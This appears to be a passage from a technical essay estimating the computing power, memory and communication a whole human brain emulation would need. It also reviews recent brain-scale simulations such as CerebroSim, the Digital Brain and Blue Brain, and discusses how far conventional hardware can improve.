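The synapses in this case change strength over short periods. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resources, which then recover, so the last spike in a rapid burst has less effect than the first. If an update takes 30 FLOP, which is a guess, 10¹⁴ synapses need 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s when the program updates them every millisecond and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it updates each one only when a spike arrives.

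| Model | Neurons alone | Total, synapses updated when a spike arrives | Total, synapses updated every millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, simple synapses | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Five-compartment neurons, short-term synaptic changes | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 to 4 × 10¹⁸ |

(All figures are in FLOP/s, for 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses with an average of one spike per second.)

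With detailed neurons, how the program handles synapses matters much less, because the neurons account for most of the operations once the program stops wasting them on synapses. Many programs use steps of a tenth of a millisecond rather than a full millisecond. Updating all the synapses that often would raise the total for detailed neurons to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues, whose own calculations are more detailed, likewise conclude that either case is within the theoretical capacity of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose first 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second.

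Neither case includes neuromodulators, glia (brain cells other than neurons) or long-term plasticity. Without long-term plasticity, the emulation couldn't form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom think a human emulation without synaptic change would probably be severely confused.

Adding a simple learning rule would not require much more computation. If a synapse changes according to the order in which its two neurons fire, the program must also update it when the receiving neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of updates. A realistic rule could require far more computation, since some models of synaptic learning track more than 30 chemicals. Tracking 30 in each of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 10 FLOP per chemical per millisecond, would take 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

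Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5 is about 20,000 times the total for five-compartment neurons, although both models describe voltages and ion channels. Most of the difference arises because they allowed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or one for every synapse. They also allowed about eight times as much computation per compartment. People who agree that a brain model needs realistic electrical behaviour can therefore still disagree by a factor of thousands about how much computing power it requires.

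The totals also leave out the computation needed to find the right settings for the model, which Zanichelli and colleagues considered too variable to estimate. Simulating one hour of brain activity with five-compartment neurons takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If builders had to try a million versions of the whole brain for an hour each, they would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 100 times what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. They could avoid most of this computation by testing small circuits first.

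### Memory and communication

A synapse takes up memory even when it is silent. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each byte per synapse adds 100 terabytes, so storing every synapse's strength as an ordinary 4-byte number takes 400 terabytes. The program must also store which neuron each synapse belongs to. An address that can pick out one of 86 billion neurons takes 5 bytes, which brings the total to 900 terabytes. Two more 4-byte numbers per synapse for short-term changes bring it to 1,700 terabytes.

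The neurons need very little memory by comparison. Five compartments with four 4-byte variables each come to about 7 terabytes for the whole brain.

The number of synapses matters more here than it did for Buttazzo's date. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at 100 to 1,000 trillion. At the top of that range, the synapses with short-term changes would fill 17,000 terabytes, more than three times the roughly 5,400 terabytes of fast memory in El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. At the bottom, they would fit easily.

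An emulation may be able to store its synapses in less memory. Theoretical and anatomical studies that Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that a synapse stores between 0.25 and 5 bits, so one byte might be enough for its strength. Addresses can be shorter if most connections are local. But an emulation can't regenerate its wiring from a formula whenever the program needs it, as a simulation of a random network can, because nobody has a formula for the wiring of an actual brain.

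One very high storage estimate, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, is a mistake. It is the top of a range that Zanichelli and colleagues repeat from Sandberg and Bostrom. The entry it comes from describes 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits (14,000 terabytes), a hundred billion times less.

Very low estimates usually measure something other than what an emulation needs. In 1986, Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people learn about 2 bits per second while awake, or about 1.5 billion bits (less than 200 megabytes) over a lifetime. That may be a fair estimate of what a person can recall, but an emulation also has to store the machinery that does the recalling.

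Moving the data can be harder than storing it. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond must read all 900 terabytes of the simple model 1,000 times a second, or 9 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the kind in the first Colossus cluster, can together read about 3 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second. They have about 100 times the arithmetic capacity needed, but they couldn't read the data fast enough to keep up with a real brain. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the traffic about a thousandfold, although computers read scattered items much less efficiently than long blocks.

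Running the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed would cut the arithmetic and data traffic per second by a factor of 100, but the emulation would still need the same amount of storage.

Spikes must also travel between chips. Michael Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, argues that estimates often leave this out. He treats memory, processors and the connections between them as separate requirements, and prices networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second.

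If every one of the 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second had to cross from one chip to another with a 5-byte address, the network would have to carry 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 4 million gigabits, per second. At $10 per gigabit per second, that capacity would cost only $40 million. This estimate of traffic is pessimistic because many neurons would share a chip with their neighbours. But the price covers only how much data the network can carry, not how quickly each message arrives. If a chip must receive the latest spikes before it can calculate the next step, even short delays leave it idle. Cremonesi and colleagues found in a 2020 analysis, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, that memory bandwidth and communication delays were important limits for every kind of neuron model they covered.

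### Matching what a brain can do

Many people who say that a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s are relying on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough for a machine to perform tasks as well as a person, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating it. Cotra drew on his analysis for her forecast of transformative AI.

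The "mechanistic method" adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. The estimate depends largely on how many spikes reach synapses each second and how many operations each arrival needs. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second and 1 to 100 operations for each, the result is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, and thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones.

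The "functional method" takes the computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical and partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. But he thought comparisons with the visual cortex gave weak evidence that the mechanistic range wasn't much too low.

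The "limit method" uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith didn't consider the method conclusive, because the step from erased bits to FLOP needs further argument, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit.

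The "communication method" uses the amount of information that moves around the brain as evidence of how much the brain computes. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked the estimates.

Joe Carlsmith personally judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that the experts he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low numbers, and that the science was far from settled. He also assumed that the machine would have all the memory and bandwidth it needed.

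None of these numbers is an estimate for emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its performance. Carlsmith's central figure is close to the total for integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses updated on demand, but the agreement doesn't independently confirm either figure, because both come mostly from counting spikes at synapses. Anyone who quotes 10¹⁵ as the requirement for an emulation is assuming that point neurons are good enough.

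The energy limit doesn't apply to emulation either. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for levels 5 to 10 are all above it. They can be higher because a computer may need thousands of operations to calculate where a molecule goes, whereas in the brain the molecule just moves. An emulation that had to follow the chemistry could easily need far more computation than the brain itself performs.

### Dendrites

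Whether point neurons are good enough depends partly on what happens in dendrites. A point neuron adds up its inputs as though they all arrived in the same place. In a real neuron, a cluster of inputs on one dendritic branch can trigger a local electrical response much larger than the sum of their separate effects, while the same inputs scattered across several branches do not. One branch can therefore respond to a combination of signals before anything reaches the cell body.

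In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a single neuron is. They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The model had hundreds of dendritic segments. They fed it random patterns of input and recorded when it fired, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond from the same inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict the spikes accurately.

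They also removed NMDA receptors from the model. These receptors pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, which helps produce the local responses in dendrites. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the extra complexity therefore came from the interaction between these receptors and the branching dendrites.

This is good evidence that a point neuron can't do everything a pyramidal neuron does, but weaker evidence about how much computation an emulation needs. The neuron that Beniaguev and his colleagues imitated was a computer model, and they drove it with random inputs that may have used abilities a living brain seldom uses. An artificial network also may not be the most efficient way to describe a neuron. If 600 compartments are enough for the original equations, each neuron needs 600 × 1,200 × 1,000, or about 7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

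Simulating all 86 billion neurons at that level of detail would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But most of them are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites, so they would need fewer compartments. About 16 billion neurons are in the cortex, and simulating just those with 600 compartments each would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

A much simpler model might also capture enough of what the dendrites do. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, who concluded that models with a few compartments could perform most of the computations then known to matter biologically, except possibly some nonlinear effects in dendrites. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations.

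A simplified neuron model can need far less computation than a detailed one and still reproduce much of a real neuron's behavior. In 2004, the computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich compared models by how many features of real neurons, such as firing in bursts, they could reproduce. An integrate-and-fire model reproduced 3 features and took 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a Hodgkin–Huxley model reproduced 19 and took 1,200. Izhikevich's own model, which has only two variables, reproduced 21 and took 13.

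The saving is smaller when accuracy matters. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the behaviour of Izhikevich's model can change with the size of the time step, and that an accurate version may need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. Izhikevich's comparison also ignored dendrites. Still, it shows that a model can produce realistic spikes without simulating every ion channel.

### Chemistry and glia

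Simulating neuromodulators would add relatively little computation, but leaving them out, as the simpler models do, is a serious omission. Sandberg and Bostrom note that neuromodulators can shift a network from one stable pattern of firing to another. In the small circuit that controls a crab's stomach, the same few dozen neurons produce different rhythms depending on which neuromodulators are present. A model with perfect wiring but no neuromodulators could therefore be limited to one of the brain's many modes of activity, perhaps one that never occurs in a waking person.

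A program could simulate how chemicals spread through the brain by dividing it into small cubes and calculating how much of each chemical moves from one cube to the next. The brain would contain 1.4 trillion cubes 10 micrometres wide, about the size of a small cell body. (Sandberg and Bostrom's published figure is a million times higher, but their formula gives 1.4 trillion.) If the program tracked 100 chemicals in each cube and updated each concentration 100 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, it would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is less than five-compartment neurons would need. Finding out which chemicals matter and what each one does to each type of cell would be harder than running the calculation.

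The same is probably true of glia, which are about as numerous as neurons. They supply neurons with fuel, clear away used neurotransmitter and insulate axons, which changes how fast spikes travel. Some also produce chemical signals, but these usually last for seconds rather than milliseconds. Even if every glial cell had 1,000 variables, each updated ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update, 86 billion cells would need only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They would need more computation if glia turned out to control synapses individually and quickly. Neuroscientists don't yet know which effects of glia an emulation would have to include.

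Simulating the chemistry inside neurons could take much more computation. Researchers have identified about 200 chemicals involved in synaptic plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many of them may serve the same few functions, such as starting a change in synaptic strength and then maintaining it. If so, a model could represent all 200 with a handful of variables per synapse. Otherwise, it has to include the finer detail of level 6 or 7.

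Even then, the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for level 6 is probably too high. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the program would update every concentration 10,000 times a second, because ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond. Much of a cell's chemistry is far slower, and changes in gene activity take minutes or hours. Updating the slow chemicals ten times a second instead would reduce the total to about 10²² FLOP/s, plus the computation needed for the fast ones.

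### Could circuits be enough?

Andregg suggests that running a human emulation may be easier than people assume, especially if it needs only a circuit-level simulation, which models neurons and their connections without the underlying chemistry. If he is right, the relevant estimates range from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and memory and communication are harder problems than arithmetic.

There is a reasonable argument that a simulated brain doesn't need to include every molecule. Neurons affect distant parts of the brain mainly through spikes. A molecule inside a neuron can matter to the rest of the brain only through its effect on what leaves the cell, usually by changing when the neuron fires or how strongly its synapses act. If a simple rule predicts those changes, the simulation can use the rule and leave out the molecule. Synapses are also noisy, and often release nothing when a spike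 arrives, so the brain can't depend on the exact position of every molecule.

But the summary has to include everything that affects the spikes, and small errors may grow. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron influenced whether a rat reported a sensation. Fiala thought an emulation needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or below to capture everything that ion channels and internal chemistry contribute. Two other participants thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9, because their builders wouldn't yet know what they could leave out. Later ones could then run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

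Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, thought it had not dealt with the central problem of "system identification", which means working out the rules of an unknown system, usually by observing how its outputs depend on its inputs. In MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected that the paper prepared for the workshop concentrated on collecting structural data and didn't explicitly address this problem. He considered system identification fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs.

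Researchers could apply this to a small piece of brain by building several models of it, from point neurons to detailed chemistry, and testing which ones correctly predict its response to new inputs. If adding chemistry stopped improving the predictions, they could leave it out. The detail needed might also depend on how long the model has to run. Gene activity and most hormones barely change over one second, so a circuit model could treat them as fixed, but over a week they affect sleep, mood and which memories last. If computers can have humanlike awareness, a circuit-level emulation might therefore have it for a few minutes long before anyone could build an emulation that learned a language or recovered from a bad night's sleep.

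## What simulations of human-brain size have shown

IBM's 2012 model had more neurons than a human brain. Since then, two groups in China have run models with 86 billion neurons and used measurements of real brains to constrain them. All of these are brain-scale simulations rather than emulations, because their builders set individual connections using averages and random numbers. They are good evidence of what conventional computers can do with a network this large, but much weaker evidence that such a network would behave like a brain.

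### From the K computer to the Digital Brain

In 2013, a Japanese and German team simulated 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. The simulation used 82,944 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), simulating one second of activity took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes. At that pace, a simulated day would take almost seven years. The network had about 2 percent as many neurons as a human brain, and the team connected them at random because they were testing their software rather than imitating a particular brain.

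Better software then made such runs much faster on the same hardware. Early versions of the team's program, NEST, sent every spike to every node, and each node discarded the spikes that had no targets there. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that sends each spike only to nodes that contain its target neurons. In a test with 520 million neurons on the German supercomputer JUQUEEN, the time needed to simulate one second fell from 28.5 minutes to 5.2 minutes, according to TOP500's *Software breakthrough paves the way for full brain simulations on exascale supercomputers*.

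In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the Digital Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs in about 3,500 nodes. If every GPU could send spikes directly to every other, the network would have to handle about 98 million pairs. Lu's team instead divided the GPUs into groups. GPUs in the same group exchange spikes directly, and a bridge forwards spikes to other groups. The program also overlaps sending, calculating and receiving so that the GPUs spend less time waiting.

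Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, were impressed by the computing but noted that the model's neurons were simplified and all of one kind. The model also had only about 560 synapses per neuron. They estimated that it included roughly a tenth of a real brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the speed of an exascale computer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. On that basis, the largest computers are about powerful enough to model every synapse if the synapses are kept simple.

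### The Jülich group and JUPITER

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, where much of NEST is developed, want to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer. Unlike the Digital Brain, their program keeps a separate record of every synapse.

According to Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, a research team showed that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER. The underlying paper is *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025). The largest network they actually ran had 230 million neurons, about 1 percent of the number planned for JUPITER, and 2.6 trillion synapses. It used 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer.

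A dry run was used to estimate how large a network Leonardo could hold. Four GPUs each built their share of a much larger network as though thousands of others were building the remainder, which showed how much memory each would need. These tests did not simulate any neurons firing. Golosio and colleagues calculated that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion connections, which they put at about 10 percent of the number in the human cortex. By the same estimate, the 100 trillion connections planned for JUPITER would be less than a third of the cortex's total.

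One reason to simulate a network at full size is that a scaled-down version can keep the average firing rate but not the correlations between neurons, as Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) explain in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*. Those correlations matter because synapses learn from the relative timing of spikes. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, also argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't, and he and his co-authors cite large artificial networks as evidence. But artificial networks get their abilities from training, and an untrained random network has no comparable abilities, however large it is.

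Lober and colleagues also found that, contrary to what most people had assumed, their own simulations were slowed mainly by nodes waiting for one another, while sending data took little time. Their model covered 32 visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. All the nodes stopped to exchange spikes after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and each had to wait for the slowest to finish calculating. The delays get worse as machines add nodes. If each node has a 1 percent chance of being late in any round, at least one of 128 nodes will be late in 72 percent of rounds.

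Their remedy is to give each brain area its own node. A spike takes at least a millisecond to travel between areas in the model, so the nodes need to stop and exchange spikes only once per millisecond, a tenth as often as before.

### How CerebroSim works

The largest simulation so far of a model of the whole human brain, by number of synapses, ran in 2026 on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes. The team worked mostly on getting spikes to the right place, adding them up correctly, and fitting the synapses into memory.

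CerebroSim divides the brain among 294,912 processes, which are copies of the program that each simulate about 290,000 neurons. Each process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. These messages average 357 bytes, but the network links are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

The program therefore bundles spikes that are going the same way. Each bundle travels to a relay, which unpacks it, keeps the spikes meant for its own neurons and repacks the rest for the next stage. Signals also take time to travel through a real brain. In CerebroSim, a spike takes 76 simulation steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send it while calculating the steps in between. It first sends the spikes that are due immediately. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, this routing made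 the simulation between 59 and 262 percent faster than one using standard communication routines.

When spikes arrive, several threads (streams of calculation running side by side) add them to the receiving neurons' inputs. If a neuron's input is 10 and two spikes worth 1 each arrive together, two threads might both read 10, add 1 and write 11, losing one spike. The usual solution is to lock the number while one thread changes it, but this makes the others wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each thread its own set of receiving neurons. Every thread reads the whole list of arriving spikes but adds only those for its own neurons, so no two threads change the same number.

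The third technique regenerates synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. A pseudo-random number generator is a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can compute a seed from the neuron's number and a few other values, then use it to generate the neuron's list of synapses. The list might begin with a synapse onto neuron 812, with strength 0.4 and a delay of 12 steps. The program delivers the spike, discards the list, and generates an identical one the next time the neuron fires.

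Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes simulating 0.78 percent of the brain. A more compact index cut memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 22 percent. They don't say whether the full run also regenerated its synapses.

CerebroSim scales well. When Feng and colleagues increased both the size of the model and the number of computing nodes 128-fold, the main part of the simulation took only about 10 percent longer. The whole-brain model ran almost four times as fast on four times as many nodes.

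The main calculation took about 49 minutes, but the paper's text doesn't give the number of seconds of brain activity this covered. The run time alone therefore doesn't show how much slower CerebroSim was than a brain.

### Why it used 1 percent of the computer's speed

Each LineShine node can perform up to 120.6 trillion operations per second, so the nodes in the CerebroSim run had a combined peak of:

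18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1.1 percent of the machine's peak. The same machine reaches about 80 percent of its peak on the standard test for ranking supercomputers, according to *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026).

That test solves a huge set of equations, and the processor can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. To deliver a spike, by contrast, the program looks up a synapse, adds its strength to one neuron's input and moves on to another neuron, often in a distant part of memory.

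The fastest memory in a LineShine node can supply about 8 trillion bytes per second, so the processors have to do about 15 operations on every byte to reach their peak speed. If a synapse's address and strength take up 8 bytes and delivering a spike takes one addition, the program does only an eighth of an operation per byte, which would limit it to about 0.8 percent of the peak. This rough estimate is close to the measured 1.1 percent partly by luck, because it leaves out the extra arithmetic of updating neurons, which would raise it, and the memory speed wasted by scattered reads, which would lower it.

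Estimates that compare a brain model's requirements with a supercomputer's advertised speed could therefore be too optimistic by a factor of about 90, at least for this kind of network. More detailed neurons don't necessarily use the computer more efficiently, since a detailed model of the mouse cortex also ran at less than 2 percent of its computer's peak speed.

### What CerebroSim leaves out

CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no dendrites. Its wiring comes from brain scans, but only at a coarse scale. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, with an average of about 870,000 per block of cortex. They estimated how likely each block was to connect to every other using a type of MRI scan that tracks water moving along nerve fibres. Within those limits, the program connects individual neurons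 at random and draws the strengths and delays of the connections from bell curves.

Two people with similar scans would get similar models, even if one spoke only Finnish and the other only Thai. The differences between their vocabularies presumably lie in connections at a much finer scale than a block of 870,000 neurons. CerebroSim meets the minimal standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues for the number and type of neurons, but it lacks the accurate connectome that the standard also requires.

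The simulation's synapses don't learn either. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to choose its settings for a whole brain. So the omission mainly reflects a gap in neuroscience, though adding plasticity would also make it harder to regenerate synapses from seeds.

If a seed gives a synapse a strength of 0.4 and a week of learning raises it to 0.63, the program will still get 0.4 when it generates the synapse again. To get 0.63, it must either store the change, which takes about as much memory as storing the strength itself, or replay everything that happened to the synapse. At one spike per second, the synapse would have received about 600,000 spikes that week. The effect of each would depend on when the receiving neuron fired, which in turn depended on thousands of other synapses that were also changing. Replaying the history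 of one synapse would mean running much of the simulation again.

If learning changed only a few synapses, the program could store those and regenerate the rest. This might work for a newly started model with a few minutes of experience, but is unlikely to work for a copy of an adult, whose brain has been changing for decades.

LineShine has enough memory to store 100 trillion synapses with short-term changes. The earlier estimate for these was 1,700 terabytes, and LineShine's 22,680 nodes have about 13,000 terabytes in total. Only about 1,450 terabytes of that is fast memory, so some of the synapses would have to go in slower memory. LineShine couldn't hold 1,000 trillion of these synapses, which would need 17,000 terabytes.

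Simulating learning also requires longer runs. Wang and Aimone note that spikes take milliseconds, while some forms of learning and many brain diseases develop over weeks or months, so they would like simulations to run much faster than real time. The model on the K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second. A model that slow would be of little use for studying how someone learns to play the piano.

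### Smaller models with more detail

Other groups have used their computing power to make each neuron more realistic. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily. Each neuron has a branching shape and is simulated as multiple connected compartments.

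The team based the cells and the connections between regions on two Allen Institute databases. Its simulation ran on 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. CerebroSim had almost 10,000 times as many neurons but performed only about three times as many operations per second, which gives some idea of how much more computation a detailed neuron needs.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as the mouse model. Simulating them in the same detail and at the same pace would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, almost five times LineShine's peak speed and more than 500 times what CerebroSim sustained. This estimate assumes that each human neuron needs no more compartments than a mouse neuron, although many human neurons are larger.

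Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told SciTechDaily that the run "shows the door is open" to much larger models. GeekWire quotes a more careful assessment that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain seem technically feasible, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. Tadashi Yamazaki, who worked on the project in Tokyo, called it "only the first step".

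The best-known detailed model is much smaller. In 2015, Henry Markram and his colleagues at the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses, with the neurons sorted into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. They reproduced several experiments on living rats and on slices of rat brain without adjusting the model to each result. They also found that the simulated tissue switched abruptly from firing in unison to firing irregularly when they changed conditions such as the calcium level.

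Markram's team used rules to place those 37 million synapses rather than tracing them in a real rat. They recorded and reconstructed a sample of neurons, filled the simulated volume with copies and variations of them, and looked for places where an axon came close to a dendrite. There were far more of these places than synapses, so they removed most of them using rules based on the measured number of synapses per connection and the spacing of synapses along axons.

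The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the Blue Brain model for inferring its wiring from where neurons touch. Two neurons can touch without forming a synapse, and experience helps determine which ones connect. A model could therefore have the right number of connections between two types of cell but connect the wrong individual cells. Such errors may not matter much for studying rhythms in the cortex, but they matter a great deal if the particular connections store what the rat has learned.

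The Blue Brain model is not a copy of any rat's cortex, and the same method would not capture an individual person. Supporters can still defend the model well as science, because nobody had a complete wiring diagram of that tissue, and a reasonable guess that reproduces experiments is better than no model.

### How well the models match real brains

| Model | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron | What its builders compared it with |
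|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | About 6,000 | Point | Nothing biological, as it was a software test |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | About 560 | Point | Human fMRI scans at rest and during a visual task |
| Jülich random network, 2025 | 11,250 | Point | Nothing biological, as it was a software test |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | About 1,200 | Point | Expected firing patterns in healthy and epileptic brains |
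| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2015 | About 1,200 | Multi-compartment | Experiments on rats and slices of rat brain |

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku is harder to assess. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state, with cells lighting up as they fire, but a lifelike picture doesn't establish that the simulated firing matches measurements from a real mouse's neurons.

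Lu's team made the most direct comparison between a simulation and recordings of a whole human brain. They adjusted the Digital Brain so that its activity matched functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of people resting or doing a visual judgment task. Wang and Aimone considered this an important result but said it described the brain only "in broad strokes".

An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall over seconds. Each point in the image covers a volume that can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scan looks much the same whichever half of them fires during a given second. Scrambling the model's connections within each of those volumes would destroy a lifetime of memories, but the model might still match the scan. Adjusting a model to match recordings is also weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones.

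Feng and colleagues published less evidence about CerebroSim's behaviour. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, or about one in 15 million, from the part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons fired steadily in the simulation of a healthy brain, while some fired in irregular clusters in the simulation of epilepsy. This is roughly what a neuroscientist would hope to see, but the team didn't report a numerical comparison with recordings from patients. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't match fMRI signals well, and suggest that better models of how neurons affect blood flow will help.

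Even the macaque model, whose wiring is more biologically detailed than a random network's, received only a limited test in the Jülich work. Golosio and colleagues checked that its firing statistics agreed with those from an earlier version of their software. That is a sensible way to find programming errors, but it would not reveal a mistake about the macaque brain that both versions shared.

Large models are also hard to correct. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes explicit spiking simulations as computationally demanding, difficult to work backwards from, and poorly suited to fitting individual people. If each trial took as long as the main CerebroSim calculation, a thousand trials would occupy most of the world's fastest supercomputer for 34 days. A thousand is very few for a model with 100 trillion synapses, so researchers adjust a few settings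 that each control huge groups of neurons, and they learn little about individual synapses from the fit.

Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". Tangermann quotes the remark in his report on the plans for JUPITER. Readers can easily miss this distinction in a headline about 86 billion neurons, because the number of neurons is the one feature these models copy almost exactly.

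The distinction also explains why the models provide so little evidence about awareness. A successful emulation would at least talk about its experiences, and people could debate whether to believe it. CerebroSim receives random background signals instead of sights and sounds, and its builders set it to imitate a brain at rest. It has no memories and no way to answer questions.

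## How far conventional hardware can improve by 2040

CerebroSim already ran on the world's fastest supercomputer, so a more detailed model would need better computers or more of them. Forecasters often use Moore's law to predict how computers will improve, but the name is used for at least six trends, which no longer advance at similar rates.

| Trend | Recent rate | Has it slowed? |
|---|---|---|
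| Transistor density | Doubled about every 2.6 years from 2017 to 2022 | Yes |
| Clock speed | Little change since about 2005 | Yes, almost to a stop |
| Cost per transistor | Small savings or none since about 2012 | Yes, though estimates differ |
| Operations per joule | Up 1.34-fold a year in AI supercomputers | Slowed around 2000, roughly steady since |
| Performance per dollar | Up about 1.3-fold a year in AI supercomputers | Yes, compared with the late 1990s |
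| Speed of the largest machine | Up 2.5-fold a year for AI, about 1.2-fold for science since 2022 | For science, but not for AI |

The figure for density comes from comparing two Nvidia chips of almost identical size. The V100 of 2017 has 21 billion transistors, and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. Nvidia's next flagship, the B200, has 208 billion, but most of that increase comes from joining two large chips.

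Further shrinking of transistors looks likely to be slow. The spacing between neighbouring transistor gates is forecast to fall from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, according to the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). If transistors moved closer together by that proportion in both directions, about 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Under Moore's law, the number would grow well over 100-fold in the same 15 years. Chip makers also plan to stack transistors, which the Belgian research centre imec has on its roadmap for the 2030s. Stacking saves area but does little to reduce the heat each transistor produces.

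### Why smaller transistors stopped saving much power

Until about 2005, shrinking a transistor made it faster and reduced the energy it needed to switch. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same proportion, its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) also falls to 0.7 of its old value. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34 of its old value. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half the power. It also takes up about half the area, so a chip can hold twice as many transistors without running hotter.

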